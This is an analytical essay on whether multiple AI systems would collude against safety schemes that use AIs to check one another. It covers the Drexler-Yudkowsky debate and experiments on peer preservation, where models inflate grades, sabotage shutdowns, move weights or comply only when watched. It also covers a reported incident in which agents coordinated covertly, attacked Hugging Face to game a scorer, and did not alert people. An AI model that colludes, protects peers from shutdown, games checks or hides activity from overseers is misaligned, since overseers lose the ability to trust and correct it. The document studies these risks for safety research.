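Adding AIs makes collusion harder only if all of them must take part. A reader of Drexler's 2022 post pointed out that dictators keep their inner circles small, and purge them, because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler replied that defectors also make large conspiracies harder. Both can be right, because a coup can succeed without everyone's support, but a single informer can expose a conspiracy.

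Suppose each AI is willing to collude with probability 20%, independently of the others:

| Number of AIs | Colluders needed | Chance that enough are willing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | All 5 | 0.03% |
| 5 | Any 3 | 6% |
| 20 | All 20 | About 1 in 95 trillion |
| 20 | Any 3 | 79% |

Going from five AIs to 20 practically eliminates a conspiracy that needs all of them, but makes one that needs any three far more likely. People therefore have to make one honest critic enough to stop a bad design. But if each of 20 critics independently and wrongly objects to 5% of safe designs, at least one will object to 64% of them. A disloyal critic could also block good work on purpose. Requiring critics to demonstrate the flaw would help, but only with flaws that people, or some other trusted judge, can recognise.

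The calculations also depend on the AIs choosing independently. If all 20 AIs have the same training and therefore make the same choice, the chance that all are willing is still 20%, so 20 copies of one model give little more protection than one. Drexler's demand for diverse AIs may therefore matter more than his demand for many of them.

### Twenty entities smarter than their keepers

Yudkowsky answered Drexler in the comments on the 2022 post. He wrote that if 20 entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, there is "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect". He said they may think of a strategy their keepers overlooked, and that people couldn't even claim to have been surprised, since the strategy would be to decide on something other than mutual defection.

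A reader argued that the AIs would be taking a risk, since people would presumably stop using a superintelligence once they caught it in a serious lie. If one AI in 20 reported the plot, only that one would stay in use. But an AI that is sure the others will keep quiet may do best by keeping quiet too, so this is not a prisoner's dilemma, as the reader called it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player should defect even if everyone else cooperates.

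Suppose one proposer and 19 checkers would share the universe equally, 5% each. If nobody reports the plan, there is a 50% chance that it works and each AI gets its share, so keeping quiet is worth 0.025. Reporting the plan is worth 0.01. A checker that is certain the other 18 will keep quiet should do the same. But if it thinks each of them will independently keep quiet with probability *p*, keeping quiet is worth only 0.025 × *p*¹⁸, and it should report unless *p* is above about 95%. A lone checker with the same chance of success and the same reward for reporting would not depend on other checkers, and keeping quiet would be worth 0.25 because its share would be half the universe.

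This game has one equilibrium in which everyone keeps quiet and another in which everyone reports. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to settle on the first, which they prefer. Drexler wants to make each AI so unsure of the others that reporting is the safer choice. Intelligence could favor either outcome, because it helps an AI see both the benefits of a conspiracy and the ways it might fail. An AI's doubts about the others also need not be independent of each other. If it thinks the same reasoning will decide what all of them do, it might be 80% sure that the whole group will keep quiet, and keeping quiet would then be worth 0.02.

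Drexler didn't accept Yudkowsky's reply as an argument against his proposal. He said people had dismissed promising approaches because of collusion, and that doing so required "something like a theorem, not handwaving about generic 'smart entities'". He claimed that at least some arrangement of AIs would avoid collusion, and an example of one that fails doesn't refute this. In the 2019 report he quoted Christiano, who had complained that the case for robust collusion rested on many unstated assumptions.

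Yudkowsky said there would be no formal proof. He granted that there is some possible set of 20 superintelligences in which one would betray the others, and another in which all 20 want what is good for humanity. He thought the difficult question was which of these sets people could obtain by training huge, opaque neural networks before the world ends.

Drexler's and Yudkowsky's claims can therefore both be true. Drexler needs only one good arrangement to exist, but engineers have to be able to find it and know they have found it. Yudkowsky can be right about most sets of superintelligences even if a careful designer might avoid them. A theorem of the kind Drexler wanted probably isn't available, because cooperation and defection can both be equilibria even in very simple games where players submit short programs.

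Another reader asked why people couldn't give some of the AIs goals that conflict with the others'. Yudkowsky accepted that if two AIs had exactly opposite utility functions, at least one might have a reason to betray the other. An AI whose goal is to minimize the number of staples gains nothing by helping one whose goal is to maximize it. But he thought this would require far more control over an AI's goals than current training methods provide. Anyone who could install the exact opposite of another AI's goal could perhaps install a good goal instead, and wouldn't need the rivalry.

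More fundamentally, Drexler disputes that these systems would be agents with such goals. He told Yudkowsky that intelligence is a property, like the ability to predict, and that a system can have it without being anything like a mind. He argued that language models can imitate agents without having an agent's goals. In his 2019 report, he also rejects the general claim that a system of very capable agents amounts to a single agent. If he is right about the systems that people will build, Yudkowsky's proposer and checker would lack the long-range goals that make the bargain attractive. For his objection to hold, systems that plan and carry out long projects must also lack such goals, which is less obvious than it is for translation systems.

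### What weaker systems could achieve

Yudkowsky had asked what people could do with weaker AIs before stronger ones destroyed the world. Drexler replied that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still excel at engineering, planning and simulated contests between attackers and defenders, so long as each task had limited time and resources. People could use these systems, he wrote, to build strong defences before anyone had a dangerous AI. The defenders would move first, could gather as many resources as they liked and could restrict what later attackers had. Whatever stronger AIs then planned would have little effect.

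In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes how people might organise such work. Several AIs compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan with advice from other AIs, specialised AIs carry it out in small steps, and a separate group monitors budgets, progress and compliance. The arrangement resembles a large company or a government department, and Drexler thinks it could use superintelligent abilities without putting any single AI in charge. The people choosing a plan would still depend on their AI advisers, so the argument about collusion applies to those advisers too.

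Yudkowsky preferred a single AI that thinks only about nanotechnology and one use for it, which he thought would leave people much safer, though still doomed. An alarm would go off if the AI began to think about minds, its programmers or other AIs, and people would abandon the whole line of research if it ever did. AIs that spy on each other have to think about deception all the time, so nobody could treat such thoughts as a warning. This is a good objection to using mutual suspicion as a safety measure, because mutual suspicion trains AIs in the skills that collusion requires. But his alternative depends on people being able to see what an AI is thinking about, and if they could do that reliably, they would also find it easier to trust the AIs that act as critics in Drexler's proposal.

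One reader thought Drexler's systems would be powerful enough but would arrive too late. The reader estimated that finishing them before general-purpose AI would take at least 100 times as many resources, because training one broad system is much easier than designing an organisation of narrow ones. If so, the world might not benefit even if Drexler is right about collusion.

### A middle position

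Another commenter found Drexler's argument convincing but agreed with Yudkowsky about debate. This commenter thought that collusion between two AIs in an unrestricted game approaches certainty as the AIs become more intelligent, and that making it unlikely would take large groups of AIs and careful design.

Two AIs could plausibly collude more easily than a large group. Each has to persuade only one other, their shares are large, and nobody else can inform on them. A large group can remove all three advantages if its members differ enough and a single objection can stop the plan. However, the commenter gave no proof of either half of the claim, and the reasoning about two AIs holds only if both care about something beyond the debate.

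The same commenter suggested limiting what a dishonest AI could affect. In some algorithms, clever guesses make the search faster but can't make the final answer wrong. For example, an AI might suggest where to look for a proof, while a simple program checks every step of any resulting proof. Disloyal AIs could waste people's time, but even by colluding they couldn't get a false theorem past the program. This works only where people can state exactly what they want proved. Nobody has a complete mathematical definition of a nanotechnological system that is safe for humanity, and an AI could propose a system that is dangerous in a way the definition doesn't cover.

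### What researchers made of item 35

Item 35 was among the arguments that the eight DeepMind researchers disagreed about most. But according to the survey, people often agreed with an argument as stated and disagreed about how much it added to the risk, so a rating could mean several things. Someone might accept that sufficiently intelligent AIs would act as a single agent and still expect checks between AIs to work for as long as people need them.

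According to the respondents, many of these disagreements depended on whether AIs will become useful for alignment research before or after they become capable of advanced deception. According to a follow-up comment on the survey, AIs' capacity for deception was lagging a little behind their usefulness, but this could change. The comment described models that are now several generations old. The commenter also guessed that the team's opinions had either stayed the same or moved somewhat towards disagreement with Yudkowsky, though nobody had repeated the survey.

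The April 2026 reappraisal of the list on LessWrong agreed with item 34 but did not endorse item 35, quoting someone else's reply instead. The reappraisal found that four years of progress had matched Christiano's predictions better than Yudkowsky's. In particular, Christiano had expected AIs to learn from many small tasks with quick feedback and then combine those skills in larger projects, which is how AI companies now train and use them.

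The reappraisal also pointed out that companies can train AIs on short, checkable tasks that help with safety, such as spotting when a model got a high score without doing the intended work, or reading transcripts to see whether a model described its actions accurately. Checkers need these skills, and disagreement 24 relies on people being able to select for them. These tasks are evidence that people can train useful checkers, but not that such checkers would stay honest if a much more capable proposer offered them a share of the universe.

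Readers of the reappraisal disagreed about how far companies can train one skill without improving the others. One argued that a model that gets much better at one job also gets better at most others. Others thought that recent training had improved other skills less than they expected, and that this was why companies buy so many separate training tasks. If skills can be trained separately, people could have an AI that is excellent at finding flaws but very bad at judging another AI's secret promises. Otherwise, training an AI to be better at checking other AIs would also make it better at conspiring with them.

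Another reader worried that the usual tests for disloyalty depend on models being too weak to hide it. One reader suggested that the danger could stay at zero for a long time and then start to rise, even though the models' abilities grow steadily throughout. A company could see its checkers behave well for generation after generation, and then release a slightly more capable one that had learned to pass the tests and deceive the company.

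## How present AI systems treat one another

Researchers have begun to record how present AI systems behave when they grade, advise and compete with one another, though nobody can yet observe two superintelligences bargaining. Most of the present systems are language models, and many work as agents, which run software and carry out long tasks without a person approving each step.

It matters why two AIs cooperate. Copies of one model that face the same problem will often make the same choice, and because they want the same thing, they can coordinate through ordinary messages without checking each other's promises. Item 35 is about AIs with different goals, such as a paperclip maximizer and a staples maximizer. Each would gain by cheating the other, so each needs evidence that the other will keep its word.

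Cooperation between similar AIs is still a danger to anyone who uses one copy to inspect another. It therefore supports the fifth step of Yudkowsky's argument, that schemes relying on rivalry between AIs fail, but it is much weaker evidence for the second step, that AIs can verify each other's conditional commitments.

### Choices against copies and predictors

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a dataset of questions about problems like Newcomb's, in which an agent's choice is evidence of what a copy or a predictor has done. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes a benchmark of this kind called DTBench. Of its 537 questions, most of them written by Oesterheld, 407 have a correct answer and test how well a model reasons about such problems. The other 130 ask what the model itself favours, such as whether to take one box or two. A model could do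 very well on the first group because it knows what every theory recommends, even if it doesn't follow any of them.

One sample question is whether Alice, who is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy a sleep mask. The mask would help an evidential agent. Without it, the agent would see the contents of the boxes, so its choice would give it no new evidence about them, and it would take both. A good predictor would foresee this and leave out the million dollars. With the mask on, the agent would take one box and probably find the million dollars.

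In the 2024 study, models that reasoned better about these problems were also more likely to take only one box, according to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*. So were models that scored higher on general tests of ability. The same post tested models from early 2026 and found that all the major ones took one box, and that they also chose to smoke in the problem of the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer. (A "thirder" gives a particular answer to a separate puzzle about probability.)

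Functional decision theory recommends both one-boxing and smoking, while causal and evidential decision theory, as usually read, each recommend only one of the two. If more capable models give this pair of answers more often, that would fit Yudkowsky's expectation that superintelligences will be able to use logical decision theory. But these are probably also the most common answers on forums such as LessWrong, and models learn from text that includes those discussions, so a model could repeat both answers without following any general rule.

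A model also does not necessarily act on the advice it gives in a quiz. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* studies a language model playing the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each copy can in effect give up one point to give the other two, so each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. The copies have the same weights and the same prompt, so they are equally likely to cooperate, but they may still choose differently in any one game because language models pick their words partly at random.

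After reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, Kimi leaned further towards causal decision theory. This would be expected if the training rewards each answer according to the points it earns. Suppose the model cooperates 60% of the time. Its cooperative answers then average 0.2 points and its defections average 1.2, so the training makes defection more likely. But the model's average across all its answers is 0.6, and that falls to 0 once it always defects. Training can therefore lead a model to defect against its copies, even though every copy ends up worse off. Whether future AIs cooperate with their copies may depend as much on how companies train them as on how intelligent they are.

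Different models might also cooperate if they knew how alike they were, as in Oesterheld's theory of similarity-based cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can lead language models to cooperate. One of its measures is how often two models give the same answer to Newcomb-like questions. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34% of the time, so 60% agreement is about two-fifths of the way from chance to complete agreement.

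Agreement on a quiz isn't the same as the probability that two models will make the same choice in a real dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, that probability has to exceed 5/7 for cooperation to have the higher expected payoff. A model could also fake agreement to win its partner's cooperation.

These tests address only the part of the second step about keeping a bargain. A model that cooperates because it predicts that its partner will reason the same way still has no way to check a promise from a partner that reasons differently.

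### Reading another player's program

Other experiments test whether language models can predict what another player's code will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The researchers also tested the models with the class names hidden, and then with every name scrambled, to prevent them from relying on helpful names in the code.

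| Model | Original code | Class names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, told to reason step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B), told to reason step by step | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The better models evidently followed the logic of the programs, since scrambling the names had little effect on their performance. They did worse on programs that made random choices. These models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are an outdated measure of what AIs can do.

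The test is also easier than the task in item 35. Tit for tat and a program that cooperates with everyone both cooperate for ten rounds against a constant cooperator, so they get the same label. An AI looking for a partner has to tell them apart, because only tit for tat gives it a reason to cooperate. The checker in item 35 also has to predict a proposer that may be a huge neural network, while the programs in the test were short and written by people.

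Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had language models write programs that played each other. One model, Kimi-K2, wrote the programs on both sides. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. Each program could read its opponent's code while playing. After every ten-round match, the agents saw each other's programs and rewrote their own, for ten matches in all. The researchers repeated each pairing ten times.

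They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with the usual payoffs, and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains one point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two whenever the opponent takes one of that colour. Cooperating means leaving the other player's coins alone.

The deceptive agents did not substantially outscore the agents they played, even though they tried hardest to exploit them and were the only type to use feints with any frequency. Agents of all three types did best against the cooperative agents, which were exploited only moderately.

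The programs also inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs like tit for tat, which don't need to read code. The agents still adapted to each other between matches. A model classified only 9.9% of the later programs as developed independently of the opponent's last program.

The agents met repeatedly, unlike Yudkowsky's proposer and checker, so most of the cooperation could have arisen even if they had never seen each other's code. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the second step than it would seem from its design.

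The experimenters also handled the hardest part of making a commitment for the agents. They ran whatever program each agent submitted, so an agent couldn't show one program and act on another. In that respect the setting resembles the case in which two opaque AIs hand a decision to a short program that both can read. The experiment shows that language models can use such an arrangement, but not that they can set one up without an experimenter to enforce the result.

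### Protecting a colleague from shutdown

Some experiments come closer to the example of the checker by testing whether one model will protect another from its overseers. In 2026, Potter and colleagues reported that language models sometimes resist the shutdown of another AI, a tendency they call peer preservation. *Peer Preservation in LLMs* describes a replication with five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash.

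In these experiments, the model either grades another agent's work or manages the server that holds the other agent's weights. If the model follows its instructions, the other agent fails its evaluation or loses its weights. The researchers recorded whether the model inflated the grade, interfered with the shutdown, moved the weights somewhere safe, or followed its instructions only when it thought people were watching. They also varied what the model knew about its past work with the other agent, using trust scores of 9.5, 5.2 and 2.1 out of 10.

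The replication confirmed the direction of the original results in most scenarios. Models favoured the other agent even when the two had worked together badly, and more so when they had worked together well. The effect sizes were less certain. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came within 10 percentage points of the original figures, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Another language model did some of the scoring, though the researchers checked a sample of 50 by hand. One reader of the post found the results very hard to interpret without the full transcripts.

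This is direct evidence for the fifth step, because people asked one AI for an honest verdict on another and sometimes got a false one. But nothing in the set-up resembles the bargain in item 35. The other agent offered no share of anything and made no commitment for the model to verify. A good working history may have made the model act as though it owed the other agent something, but that agent was about to disappear and couldn't return the favour.

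In the most informative test, the researchers replaced the other agent with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. In the four models tested this way, the rate of misconduct did not differ significantly between AI and human colleagues. If the models were siding with AIs against people, they should have protected the AI more. They seem instead to be lenient towards any colleague in trouble. This leniency makes them unreliable inspectors, but it does not support the fourth step, which puts humans outside the group.

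Leniency and bargaining also need different remedies. If working history makes a checker lenient, people could hide that history from it, or not tell it what will happen to an agent that fails. This would probably reduce the leniency but not remove it, because the models also favoured colleagues they had reason to distrust. It would do little against the bribe in item 35, because that bribe is part of the design the checker has to examine.

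Further tests give mixed evidence about how the tendency will develop. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger models generally protected their peers less, though the decline wasn't steady. Reasoning more before acting made Gemini 3 Flash protect its peers more, but made GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 protect theirs less. When Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning almost always acknowledged that it was violating its instructions and gave a justification, so it had not simply misunderstood the task.

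The researchers also followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The combined rate of the four kinds of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points. But the rate of moving the weights fell from 9.1 points to 2.8, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. This matters for Christiano's argument that people can select checkers by their behaviour, because training this one small model reduced the most conspicuous kind of disloyalty while a less noticeable kind became more common.

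### The message board of July 2026

The largest known case of AIs cooperating against the wishes of the people in charge happened by accident. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a hacking test in which each agent must break into a target program through one specified flaw. An estimated 30–40% of the targets can't be broken that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but some found a way to leave messages where others could read them.

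In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents then used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The agents included instances of more than one OpenAI model. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

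Many of the agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they wanted to fool the automatic scorer. They hoped that Hugging Face held information about how the scorer worked. The investigators had AIs classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one motive per agent. Of the 100 agents, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Another agent had assigned the work to 25 of them, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

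The incident strongly supports the first step, that AIs can gain by cooperating. The agents reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. They divided the work, assigned tasks, and passed on notes when their time was running out. While it was active, a single coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all assignments.

But these agents had little to compete for. A trick that fooled the scorer would have worked for all of them, and one agent's success wouldn't have lowered another's score. Sharing a discovery usually took only the effort of posting it. The agents therefore rarely faced the third step, in which the AIs settle on a division. The paperclip and staples maximizers do face it, because they have to divide something that each wants for itself. The investigators found a few explicit trades, in which one agent offered help in return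 for the same help, but these were a very small part of the activity.

Some agents did volunteer for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing, and research on the board often depended on them. One agent promised to run such an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the result would help hundreds of others. The first agent's recorded reasoning suggests it went ahead, although the investigators couldn't confirm this.

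Nothing bound the volunteer to this apparent commitment. If it had refused, the other agent could only have argued. The agents also didn't need to inspect each other's networks to work together. They had the same developer and similar tasks, and they often seemed to understand messages that would have meant little to an outsider. One researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might also explain why they accepted assignments so readily.

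The agents came closest to verification after one accidentally posted under another's name. Some then began signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. At least 19 agents published keys, and they had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. A signature shows who made a promise, but doesn't guarantee that the sender will keep it. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

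The incident also bears on Drexler's hope that a single informer could expose a conspiracy. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some had ethical doubts. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But a search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did so. Some thought reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it.

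This isn't a fair test of Drexler's proposal, because OpenAI's agents were similar to each other and none was assigned to watch the rest. The result is still discouraging for people who run many copies of similar models without such precautions, because they can't count on one of them to raise the alarm unprompted.

Humans were outside this group because they weren't looking and nobody told them, not for the reason in item 34. Better monitoring can fix both problems. The agents wrote in a clipped form of English, and the investigators could sort about 93% of the entries by type with simple pattern-matching. People could have followed much of the conversation if they had been reading it at the time.

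The investigators warn that their evidence is limited. They spent six days at OpenAI, had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and couldn't run experiments on the internal model that was mainly responsible. Their figures for how many agents took part are therefore better supported than their explanation of why the agents did so.

### Collusion and conflict in the same group

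*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* distinguishes the danger of collusion from those of conflict, in which AIs with different goals fail to reach an agreement that would be better for all of them, and miscoordination, in which AIs that want the same thing get in each other's way. Evidence of one is not evidence against the others, since the agents on the message board were colluding and miscoordinating at the same time.

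The agents invented rules for shared equipment that let an agent ask others to hold off or veto a proposal. Sometimes the rules worked well. When a file disappeared and the agent responsible for it didn't answer, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then put up its own copy. The first agent later returned and thanked it. Another agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when nobody replied in time. Other agents ignored requests to hold off, or expressed frustration when someone seemed to have overwritten their work.

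Anyone who claims that intelligent agents in general behave as a single agent would have to explain why these agents failed even though they had almost nothing to disagree about. A defender of item 35 can answer that these agents were far below its threshold. They were also inventing their rules as they went along, and they improved them within days.

Agents with conflicting instructions have had more trouble cooperating. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the agents' average match scores to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their own score completely replaced both the cooperative and the deceptive ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also mention an earlier experiment in which reinforcement-learning agents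 could see each other's strategies but still did not learn to cooperate.

Such failures are only partly reassuring to people who want AIs to check each other. The agents on the message board adopted signatures because impersonation was disrupting their work, and this helped them continue an attack. Signatures would also help honest AIs avoid quarrels.
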